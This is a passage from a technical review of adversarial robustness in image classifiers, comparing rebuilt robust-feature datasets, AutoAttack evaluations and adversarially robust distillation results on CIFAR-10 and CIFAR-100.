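Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. His attack fools one network while ensuring that several separately trained networks still predict the original class. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds of attack. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% test accuracy with random wrong labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on Nakkiran's gave 11.3% and 7.8%, which is about chance. Crawford and colleagues call Nakkiran's kind adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

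Rebuilding images can remove a pattern from the training data, but it's much less clear that it can help with a blind spot that didn't come from such a pattern.

### How to rebuild an image

Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that they had trained adversarially against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be its penultimate-layer features for an image $x$. They did the following for each training image, such as a photograph of a cat.

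1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class. Suppose it shows a truck.
2. Compute the robust network's features for both images.
3. Change the truck's pixels by a small step that brings its features closer to the cat's, and keep every pixel within the valid range.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, then save the result with the label "cat".

The rebuilt image $x_r$ is thus an approximate solution of

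$$\min_{x_r} \left\| g(x_r) - g(x) \right\|_2 .$$

Feature matching in the previous section compared the same kind of quantity, but there the images stayed fixed and the student's weights changed.

Starting from an unrelated image is what should get rid of the non-robust features. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the truck photograph. Since the starting image could have come from any class, these leftovers don't predict the label "cat", and ordinary training gains nothing by using them. In the rebuilt dataset $\hat{D}$, the aim is therefore

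$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}\left[y f(x)\right] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[y f(x)\right] & \text{if the robust network uses } f, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the original data. The optimisation enforces the first line. The second line rests on an assumption, which Ilyas and colleagues state openly, that changing the features the robust network uses leaves all the others alone.

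The method works perfectly in the two-pixel example. Suppose the robust network uses only the strong pixel, and we rebuild the image (1, 0.1) starting from (−1, −0.1). Only the strong pixel changes, so the result is (1, −0.1). Half the rebuilt images with label +1 have a weak pixel of 0.1 and half have −0.1. The only linear classifier that outputs $y$ on all of them has weights (1, 0), and gradient descent finds it from any starting point. A student that began with the fragile weights (0, 5) kept nearly all of its fragility when it matched its teacher's logits on the original data, but training on the rebuilt data would correct it.

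The method takes a lot of computation. Running a thousand steps per image takes about as much as 125 epochs of adversarial training with a seven-step attack on the same network. But a laboratory only has to rebuild the images once, and can then train any number of students on them.

### How robust the students were

Ilyas and colleagues measured robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, using PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They built some datasets from random training images and others from random noise. Building from noise took 10,000 steps per image.

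| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust network's features, from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust network's features, from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Normal network's features, from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Normal network's features, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

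The student trained on images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network's features reached 58% of that network's robust accuracy at the smaller radius and 31% at the larger one. It was trained without attacks or direct access to the robust network.

The lower rows show the control, in which Ilyas and colleagues used the same procedure with a normal network's features. The student gained no robustness, so the robustness in the upper rows came from the robust network's features and not from the rebuilding itself. Unlike the images in the upper rows, the control images tended to resemble the pictures they started from (a truck labelled "cat" still looked like a truck), because a small change is enough to match a normal network's features.

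About half of the student's lost robustness seems to be ordinary overfitting. Under attack at radius 0.25, it correctly classified 77.33% of the rebuilt training images, 62.49% of images that Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt from the test set, and 48.27% of the original test images. The second drop is almost as large as the first and reflects the difference between rebuilt and natural images.

Ilyas and colleagues report that other architectures gave the same results, but they don't give the numbers. This suggests that the images don't encode the robust network's weights in a form that only the same architecture could use. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, they argue similarly that because the experiments with mislabelled images work across architectures, those images can transfer features but not weights.

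They also tested robust accuracy against stronger attacks. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD, and 1,000 steps with a different loss, lowered it by no more than two points. But both attacks rely on gradients, and AutoAttack did not exist yet.

### What AutoAttack found

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of a ResNet50 trained against per-pixel perturbations, then trained four smaller architectures on the rebuilt images. The table gives averages over three runs for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, alongside results for adversarially trained networks of the same architectures.

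| Student | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Adversarially trained: PGD-20 | Adversarially trained: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

Three of the four students looked more robust than the adversarially trained networks under PGD-20, which is a warning sign. They had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

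The individual attacks show that this was gradient masking. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD left the three-layer network with 52.18% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it with 0.03%. Tsilivis and colleagues trace the problem to overconfidence, the same fault that made defensive distillation look robust. During training, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on the test images that the network classified correctly and grew on those it got wrong.

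The same thing happened with a dataset made without any robust network. The method adjusts the training images directly, so that a simple mathematical model of a very wide network trained on them would withstand PGD. The three-layer network trained on these images scored 67.03% under PGD-20 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Training on images chosen to make gradient attacks fail can apparently mask a network's gradients without making it robust.

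Still, some of their choices may have encouraged masking. They trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data without augmentation, which gives a network plenty of time to become overconfident. They also picked the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD, and this favours networks on which PGD fails.

The radius was also far larger than any in the original tests. Tsilivis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test students trained on the public dataset from Ilyas and colleagues, with a Euclidean radius of about 0.25. The VGG11 student kept 26.33% accuracy and the ResNet20 student 7.21%, both above zero but well below the 48% in the original paper.

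### Augmentation restores part of the robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected to the lack of augmentation and measured its effect. They trained students on images rebuilt from the features of a network robust to Euclidean perturbations, then evaluated the students with AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 | AutoAttack, 4/255 per pixel |
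|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Flips and crops more than doubled robust accuracy but added only four points of clean accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues also found that augmentation improved robustness much more than clean accuracy when they used soft labels.

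With augmentation, Li and colleagues almost reproduced the original result at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. They report 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over several runs, compared with the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported under PGD. The architectures differ, so the match could be partly luck, but this result shows no sign of the collapse that Tsilivis and colleagues saw. At 4/255, the student scored 14.35% under PGD with 1,000 steps and 12.37% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap between these attacks.

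Even so, Li and colleagues rightly call this robustness limited. It was lower still when the source network had been trained against per-pixel attacks. That student scored 14.14% against attacks with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and only 3.52% against per-pixel attacks of 4/255, even though its source network had been trained to resist per-pixel attacks.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the rebuilt images would also produce robustness in self-supervised learning, where a network learns features from images without labels. They trained networks to tell different images apart, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. Next, they trained a linear classifier on each network's features, again using the rebuilt images. The least robust classifier scored 0.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and none reached a level of robustness they considered meaningful.

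They conclude that the supposedly robust features are not robust in general. I would be cautious about applying this result to ordinary students.

Each rebuilt image still contains patterns from the starting image. These patterns don't predict the label, so using them doesn't help a student that learns from labels. But they do help a network that trains without labels, where the task is to tell one image from another or fill in a missing patch.

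### A gap that PGD can find

Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images from the features of a ResNet50 that had been trained against per-pixel perturbations of up to 8/255. They trained another ResNet50 on the rebuilt images for 200 epochs, using flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes as augmentation, and tested its robustness with PGD-100.

| ResNet50 trained on | Clean accuracy | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
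|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, normally | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarially | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Images rebuilt from the normal network | 81.5% | 3.4% | – | 2.0% |

At 3/255, the student kept about half of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. At 8/255, it did no better than the control. Results on SVHN were similar. At 8/255, the student scored 12.7% and the adversarially trained network scored 63.2%.

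These scores are probably somewhat high, because the attack was targeted. It pushed each image towards one chosen wrong class, which is usually harder than reaching any wrong class. The adversarially trained network scored 61.6%, well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured at the same radius with an untargeted attack.

Gradient masking can't explain this gap, because PGD found an adversarial example for nearly every image at 8/255. AutoAttack might lower the 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, but that would widen the gap.

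### Do the attacks use features or blind spots?

If the student doesn't exhibit gradient masking, it might have blind spots of the kind Nakkiran constructed. Adversarial training could remove them while training on rebuilt images leaves them in place. Crawford and colleagues expected this and devised a measure to test it.

The measure relies on the fact that networks trained in the same way from different random weights tend to learn similar decision boundaries. If an attack changes a pattern that is really in the data, it should affect all of these networks. If it exploits a blind spot in one network's weights, the others should hardly react. Crawford and colleagues therefore trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one. With $\tilde f$ for the average output of the four, the score of an adversarial example is

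$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{src}),\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\bar d} .$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the outputs for the original and the attacked image, which measures how different the two probability distributions are. The denominator $\bar d$ is the average of this distance between clean images of the two classes. Suppose an attack makes one network classify a cat as a dog. If the other four still classify it as a cat, the score is close to 0 and the example is a bug. If their output changes as much as it would between a typical cat and a typical dog, the score is 1.

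A separate check supports this reading. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with Nakkiran's attack and with ordinary PGD, then applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network returned to the original class on 85.7% of Nakkiran's examples, but only 4.5% of the ordinary ones. Blind spots are evidently so narrow that a small shift of the image moves an example out of them, whereas changes to real patterns survive the shift.

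The next table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10, and so look like bugs.

| Attacked network | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained on images rebuilt from the robust network | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% |
| Adversarially trained | – | 42.8% | 36.6% |

At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful attacks on the student also affected the other four networks, so blind spots can't explain most of the gap at that radius. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the student had gone back to using non-robust features, even though its training images were supposed to contain none.

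The case is weaker at 3/255, where two fifths of the successful attacks look like bugs and the student has already lost half of the robustness. The measure is also limited at every radius because the four extra networks share the attacked network's architecture and training. An attack that affects all of them may exploit a weakness common to such networks, whether or not it corresponds to a predictive pattern in natural photographs.

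### Rebuilding the images a second time

As a further test, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 by matching the student's penultimate features instead of the robust network's, and compared the three sets of images.

Images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network looked like the target class, while those rebuilt from a normal network looked like the pictures they had started from. The second-order images, rebuilt from the student, were much closer to the normal network's. A barely noticeable change was enough to give a picture of one class the student's features for another, as one would expect if those features are non-robust.

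This comparison is visual. Crawford and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a network trained on the second-order images, where near-zero robust accuracy would have been firmer evidence. They also didn't test the student with their more direct measure, the smallest perturbation that fools a network when the attack follows the gradients of the other networks instead of its own. The largest change this perturbation makes to any pixel averages 0.013 (about 3/255) for normal networks and 0.051 (13/255) for adversarially trained ones. If the student's features have become fragile again, its value should be close to 0.013.

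### Norm, radius and attack

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the tests differed greatly in severity. A Euclidean perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 2.3/255. A per-pixel attack at 3/255 can reach a Euclidean length of 0.65, and one at 8/255 can reach 1.74. The largest radius in the original paper was therefore smaller than the smallest one Crawford and colleagues used on the student.

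| Study | Source network resists | Student | Augmentation | Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Euclidean | ResNet-50 | Yes | PGD, Euclidean 0.5 | 21.85% |
| Li and colleagues | Euclidean | ResNet-18 | Yes | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 | 18.93% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Euclidean | VGG11 | No | PGD-20, Euclidean 0.5 | 47.49% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Euclidean | VGG11 | No | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 | 6.94% |
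| Li and colleagues | Per-pixel | ResNet-18 | Yes | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 3.52% |
| Crawford and colleagues | Per-pixel | ResNet50 | Yes | Targeted PGD-100, 3/255 | 42.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues | Per-pixel | ResNet50 | Yes | Targeted PGD-100, 8/255 | 2.0% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Per-pixel | VGG11 | No | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.40% |

Training on rebuilt images seems to give a student real but modest robustness to small perturbations, and almost none at 8/255. The outlier is the 47.49% accuracy under PGD-20, which falls to 6.94% under AutoAttack. The 42.2% under a targeted attack at 3/255 also looks high beside the 3.52% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The two figures may be compatible, because a targeted attack is milder than AutoAttack and accuracy under it fell steeply, to 9.3% at 5/255.

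### Why the robustness doesn't survive

Misleading gradients explain why PGD and AutoAttack gave Tsilivis and colleagues such different robustness estimates, but not why students trained with augmentation still lose nearly all their robustness at larger perturbation radii, since PGD works properly on those students.

Li and colleagues suggest that the data are only one source of fragility, and that the network itself needs protection during training. Other results from Crawford and colleagues suggest that blind spots, which would fit this view, are a small part of the problem. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks on a normal network from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. Robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, because with fewer blind spots to exploit, the attack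 mostly succeeded by changing features instead.

The remaining explanation is that non-robust features return because robust ones are partly made of them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found evidence for this kind of entanglement in normal networks. They distinguish non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones from those that aren't, and argue that at least some non-robust features respond to the same patterns as robust features. If so, an image that contains one of these robust features will also contain the non-robust feature entangled with it.

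In a variant of the pixel example, an image has 100 pixels, each equal to $0.1y$, and the attacker may change it by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Each pixel is a non-robust feature because a change of just over 0.1 flips its sign, while the sum of the pixels is robust because flipping its sign takes a distance of more than 1. Suppose a robust network uses only the sum, and its features are used to rebuild an image of class +1 from one of class −1. Every pixel rises by the same amount, from −0.1 to 0.1, so each one still predicts the label perfectly. The rebuilt dataset is identical to the original, and a student that relies on a single pixel fits it without error.

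The construction fails here because the features outside the robust network's list changed. Starting from noise would help in this example, because the pixels would vary at random around the right total and their sum would predict the label better than any single pixel. Ilyas and colleagues' student scored higher at radius 0.5 when they built its images from noise, with 29.40% compared with 21.85%. But there was no difference at radius 0.25, and the noise images also took ten times as many steps.

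Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network learns, because they also depend on how the network processes its input. The entanglement account is still an inference from attack transfer and the appearance of some images, but it fits the results for feature matching. Awais and colleagues trained a student on natural images with a loss that tied its channel maps to a robust teacher's, and it kept 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues trained their student on images rebuilt from a robust network's features, without such a loss, and it kept 2.0% accuracy at the same radius under a weaker attack.

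## What perturbed training inputs add

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) comes from the same paper as the clean-distillation result of 38.21%. The two methods differ only in that ARD attacks the student at every training step, so comparing them shows how much robustness depends on the perturbed inputs.

### One change to the loss

On each image, ARD minimises

$$\alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\, T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t(x), y\big), \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(S^t(x+\delta), y\big).$$

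In clean distillation, the first term contains $S^t(x)$. ARD replaces it with $S^t(x+\delta)$ and changes nothing else, so the teacher still labels the clean image.

For each batch, Goldblum and colleagues run ten steps of PGD against the current student and then update its weights. The attack uses the true label even at $\alpha = 1$, where the label no longer appears in the training loss.

The teacher could label the perturbed image instead. Goldblum and colleagues tried this, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* found the same with its own method, RSLAD, which uses the teacher's soft labels throughout training, including to generate the attack. A ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack with labels from clean images and 49.79% with labels from perturbed images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust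 Teachers* (2026) compared teacher features from clean and perturbed images in certified training, which aims for networks whose robustness can be proved. Features from clean images again worked better at a radius of 2/255.

However, a later method called AdaAD has the teacher label perturbed images and help choose the perturbations. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* reports that AdaAD reached 52.43% and RSLAD 50.58% with the same teacher. The label may therefore matter less than how it combines with the attack.

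### Two teachers and two kinds of input

Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on clean and on perturbed CIFAR-10 inputs, in each case with a normal and with a robust ResNet18 teacher. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Source of the labels | Clean inputs | Perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ResNet18 | 93.53% / 0.0% | 84.18% / 44.61% |
| Robust ResNet18 | 76.86% / 38.21% | 79.47% / 50.22% |
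| True labels, no teacher | – | 80.50% / 46.90% |

Perturbing the training inputs adds 44.61 points of robust accuracy with the normal teacher and 12.01 with the robust one. Replacing the normal teacher with the robust one adds 38.21 points when the training inputs are clean and 5.61 when they are perturbed.

If the effects of the robust teacher and the perturbed inputs simply added up, the student with both would score 82.82% under attack. It can't score that high, because it classifies only 79.47% of clean images correctly. But its score under attack is also well below 79.47%, probably because the teacher and the inputs both discourage it from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, so either one reduces that reliance less when the other is already in use.

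The two-pixel images $(y, 0.1y)$ show why even a fragile teacher can produce a robust ARD student. A student with weights (0, 10) already matches the robust teacher's logit of 1 on the image (1, 0.1), so clean distillation would leave it unchanged. An attack with a radius of 0.2 moves the weak pixel to −0.1 and the student's logit to −1, while the target stays at 1. If the student minimises the squared error, each update raises the strong pixel's weight and lowers the weak pixel's. Training ends with weights of about (2.46, 9.69), and the student's robust radius grows from 0.1 to 0.28. A fragile teacher with weights (0, 10) would have supplied the same target, because it also outputs 1 on the clean image.

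A real robust teacher does add robustness, and later work confirms this under AutoAttack. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) trained students on perturbed images, using a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's outputs on those images. The table compares its results with those above and with RSLAD's. All three rows are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with students trained on perturbed inputs.

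| Student | Attack | Normal teacher | True labels | Robust teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (Goldblum and colleagues) | PGD-20 | 44.61% | 46.90% | 50.22% |
| ResNet-18 (*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*) | AutoAttack | 42.87% | 45.83% | 51.49% |
| ResNet-18 (Maroto and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 44.63% | 46.99% | 47.66% |

In all three cases, training on a normal teacher's labels gave two to three points less robustness than training on the true labels. Robust teachers' labels gave 0.7 to 5.7 points more. The comparisons aren't perfectly matched. Maroto and colleagues tuned the settings for clean accuracy with normal teachers and for robustness with robust ones, which widens the gap between the two kinds of teacher. RSLAD's students also trained for three times as many epochs as the network trained on true labels, though training that network for longer made it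 slightly less robust.

Maroto and colleagues found that their robust teacher helped more on CIFAR-100, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 19.67% with true labels to 24.61%. They suggest that soft labels are more useful there because many of the 100 classes resemble each other.

ARD students can also be more robust than their teachers. The MobileNetV2 student scored 50.22% and a ResNet18 student scored 51.21%, while their ResNet18 teacher scored 44.46%. The retained shares would be 113% and 115%, so they can't measure how much robustness the students inherited. Most of an ARD student's robustness comes from its own training against attacks, so a high ARD score is weak evidence that soft labels carry robustness. The clean-input column of the first table is a better test of this.

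### Perturbations that target the teacher

Perturbed inputs don't help much unless they are made against the student. When Goldblum and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 student on adversarial images made against the teacher, its score rose only from 38.21% to 38.33%.

Adversarial images made against a robust teacher change the patterns that the teacher uses. A student may respond to those patterns correctly and still rely on others that the attack did not change. Suppose an image has one strong pixel and two weak ones, $(y, 0.1y, 0.1y)$, and the teacher uses only the strong pixel. An attack on the teacher moves only that pixel, say from 1 to 0.8. A student with weights (1, 10, −10) gives the teacher's logit on both the clean and the attacked image, because its two large weights cancel on every image it has trained on. Yet its radius is below 0.05. An attack on this student would expose the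 problem by moving the two weak pixels in opposite directions, so that the large weights no longer cancel.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the attack's target. Goldblum and colleagues describe the idea as teaching the student how the teacher behaves at adversarial points, so the teacher probably labelled the perturbed images, whereas in ARD it labels the clean ones. But that difference in labels lowered RSLAD's score by less than two points, while ARD scores about twelve points above the 38.33%.

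### What the extra robustness costs

The ten attack steps make ARD slow, so Goldblum and colleagues also built a faster version, Fast ARD, from "free" adversarial training. A single backward pass can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights, and Fast ARD uses them to update the perturbation and the student. It repeats this $m$ times on each batch, keeping the perturbation from one repeat to the next. It makes $200/m$ passes through the data instead of 200, so the total number of weight updates stays the same.

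They measured training times for MobileNetV2 on one graphics card, with a TRADES WideResNet as the teacher.

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean distillation | 5.13 | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| Fast ARD, $m=4$ | 5.15 | 83.51% | 37.07% |
| Fast ARD, $m=8$ | 5.10 | 76.38% | 36.85% |
| ARD | 41.06 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 41.09 | 80.50% | 46.90% |

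Full ARD takes eight times as long as clean distillation and more than doubles the student's robust accuracy. It takes no longer than adversarial training without a teacher. The teacher adds little computation because it only labels clean images, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that a laboratory can store the teacher's outputs in advance.

Fast ARD is the stronger argument against clean distillation because, in the same five hours, it gains about 15 points of robust accuracy and loses two points of clean accuracy. An intermediate setting, ARD with four attack steps instead of ten, reached 46.49% robust and 84.28% clean accuracy. Based on the number of passes through the student, it should take somewhat less than half as long as ten-step ARD.

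Goldblum and colleagues write that fast ARD also beats their most robust clean-distilled MobileNetV2, but that student, distilled from the robust ResNet18, scored 38.21%, higher than fast ARD's best of 37.07%. The fast ARD student is almost seven points better on clean images, however, and it learned from a teacher whose robustness transfers poorly through clean inputs. They don't report results for a fast ARD student taught by the ResNet18.

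Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose clean distillation with soft labels alone. This method is competitive with fast ARD only when the teacher is easy to copy, and a laboratory can't judge that from the teacher's robust accuracy. Clean inputs are easier to justify in practice when the student also matches the teacher's internal features. Using channel maps, Awais and colleagues trained a much larger student to 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack without perturbed images.

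### Taking the perturbed term away

The contrast is starkest on CIFAR-100. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained WideResNet into a MobileNetV2, with 7% of the loss weight on the true labels. The student's accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.00% after clean distillation and 27.64% after ARD, compared with 28.36% for the teacher. Its clean accuracy was 76.38% after clean distillation but only 55.47% after ARD.

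One later ablation seems to contradict this completely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Contrastive Distillation with Adaptive Denoising*, use a loss that is lower when the student's prediction for an image is closer to the teacher's prediction for that image than the student's predictions for other images are. One term applies this to clean images and another to perturbed ones. They removed each term in turn on CIFAR-100, at 8/255.

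| Student | Terms used | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Both | 36.29% | 27.05% |
| ResNet-18 | Clean only | 30.40% | 26.33% |
| ResNet-18 | Perturbed only | 35.84% | 25.20% |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | 37.02% | 26.56% |
| MobileNetV2 | Clean only | 30.78% | 26.14% |
| MobileNetV2 | Perturbed only | 36.71% | 25.67% |

Under AutoAttack, the students trained without the perturbed term lost less than a point of accuracy and were more robust than those trained with the perturbed term alone. The ResNet-18 student kept 88% of the robust accuracy of its teacher, a large WideResNet that scores 30.03%. If this is right, it is the best result for clean distillation from outputs alone, on a dataset where Goldblum and colleagues' students gained almost no robustness.

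It would also make a student trained on clean images about as robust as students trained with perturbed images by much more recent methods. *CARD* (2026) reports 25.55% to 26.40% accuracy under AutoAttack for three such methods, using the same student architecture and dataset but a different teacher.

There are reasons to doubt the 26.33% result. In the formula for the clean term, the sum over other images runs to twice the batch size, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what the extra half contains. If it contains the perturbed copies, the "clean only" students did train on perturbed inputs. The full method also has an unusually large gap between attacks, with 61.25% under PGD-20 and 49.88% under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which suggests some gradient masking. AutoAttack should overcome most of that masking, so it doesn't account for the 26.33%. Wang and colleagues credit the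 relations between images with transferring the robustness. Repeating the experiment with code that demonstrably uses no perturbed images would settle whether those relations transfer it.

Other ablations keep the perturbed term and vary the weight of the clean one. Goldblum and colleagues report, without giving figures, that adding a term for matching the teacher on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robust accuracy. RSLAD's loss includes such a term. Its student's accuracy under PGD-20 rose quickly as the perturbed term's weight increased to match the clean term's, then stayed near 55.9%, with the best result at five to one in favor of the perturbed term. Giving the clean term up to half the total weight therefore did little harm to RSLAD's robustness. The two methods use different temperatures and attack objectives, either of which could explain the disagreement.

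*DARD* (2025) reports that its ResNet-18 student did better with the teacher's labels on both clean and perturbed images than with labels on perturbed images alone.

### Strong teachers that still fail

Perturbed inputs make a student robust but don't guarantee that it benefits from its teacher. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, the best of six teachers for a ResNet-18 was a mid-sized WideResNet with 53.08% AutoAttack accuracy. The most robust teacher, at 57.20%, produced a slightly weaker student. The usual explanation was that a small student can't imitate a very large teacher.

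Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung tested this in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, published in December 2025, and found that size alone doesn't explain the failures. Instead, they looked at whether the student's adversarial examples also affect the teacher. With $\delta_S$ for the student's worst perturbation of an image and $\delta_T$ for the teacher's, they call the image transferable if

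$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S),\,T(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S),\,T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

In words, the teacher's output on the student's perturbed input is closer to its output under the teacher's own worst perturbation than to its output on the clean input. The table gives results for ResNet-18 students trained with RSLAD on CIFAR-10. The last column measures robust overfitting as the drop in PGD-20 accuracy from the student's best epoch to its last.

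| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Transferable images | Student, AutoAttack | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 98.1% | 52.21% | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 67.7% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 19.9% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 14.9% | 41.08% | 7.01 |

The smallest network in this table, WideResNet-28-10, was the worst teacher, so a gap in size can't fully explain poor teaching. Lee and Chung found that the two failing teachers stay very confident on the student's adversarial images. When they made a good teacher's outputs more confident by mixing in true labels, students trained on different parts of the data disagreed more under attack, and overfitting increased.

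They then built a method, SAAD, that gives an image more weight when the teacher is less certain about its perturbed version. With the WideResNet-94-16 teacher, the student reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best of six earlier methods reached 44.94%. Adding a clean term, mainly for images on which the teacher is confident, raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered robustness by only 0.2 points.

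It is less certain that transferability is the cause. Training on only the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00%, training on the other 45,161 gave 43.05%, and training on everything gave 44.42%. Each transferable image clearly contributes more, but training on the rest alone worked nearly as well. RSLAD's teacher also labels only clean images, so its response to the student's perturbations is not part of the loss and can't affect the student directly.

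In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung call the lack of transferable images a symptom and look for the cause in training images that a student can't learn robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six robust training methods. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, even at the epoch when each network was most robust. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can therefore be confident about images for which a small student has no usable robust feature.

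Their explanation rests on the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit, which with two classes is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student has learned nothing useful about an image, its probability is 0.5. An uncertain teacher also gives 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. A confident teacher gives nearly 1, so the gradient stays large until the student memorises an accidental detail of the image.

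Lee and Chung prove this for a small two-layer student network that can't detect one of the two robust features in its data. Under their assumptions, the student learns the other robust feature from both kinds of teacher. With an uncertain teacher, the student's error under attack approaches zero on new images that contain this feature. With a confident teacher, memorised noise overwhelms the feature, and this error is at least about one half.

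Their experiments on real images agree with the theory. They compared two robust teachers by the average entropy of their outputs on the images that students can't learn. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.30. Across five distillation methods, students of the teacher with an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of the teacher with an entropy of 1.882 averaged 50.59%.

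### Could the same faults spoil clean distillation?

Neither paper tested distillation on clean inputs alone. The 2025 paper excludes methods that match gradients or features on clean inputs as a separate line of work, and the 2026 paper always perturbs the student's inputs.

The theory's result on confident labels could carry over most easily, because it concerns the teacher's output and not the attack. In the theory, distillation from a confident teacher is nearly identical to adversarial training on true labels. This fits well with the table of teachers, where the student of WideResNet-28-10 scored 41.08% and adversarial training of the same architecture without a teacher gave 40.85%.

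On clean inputs, the same fault would do far more damage, because the student would fall back on ordinary training. The available figures are consistent with this. Across Lee and Chung's fifteen teachers, the average robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 students ranged from 41.81% to 51.87%. Goldblum and colleagues distilled MobileNetV2 students on clean images from three robust CIFAR-10 teachers, and those students' robust accuracy ranged from 5.46% to 38.21%.

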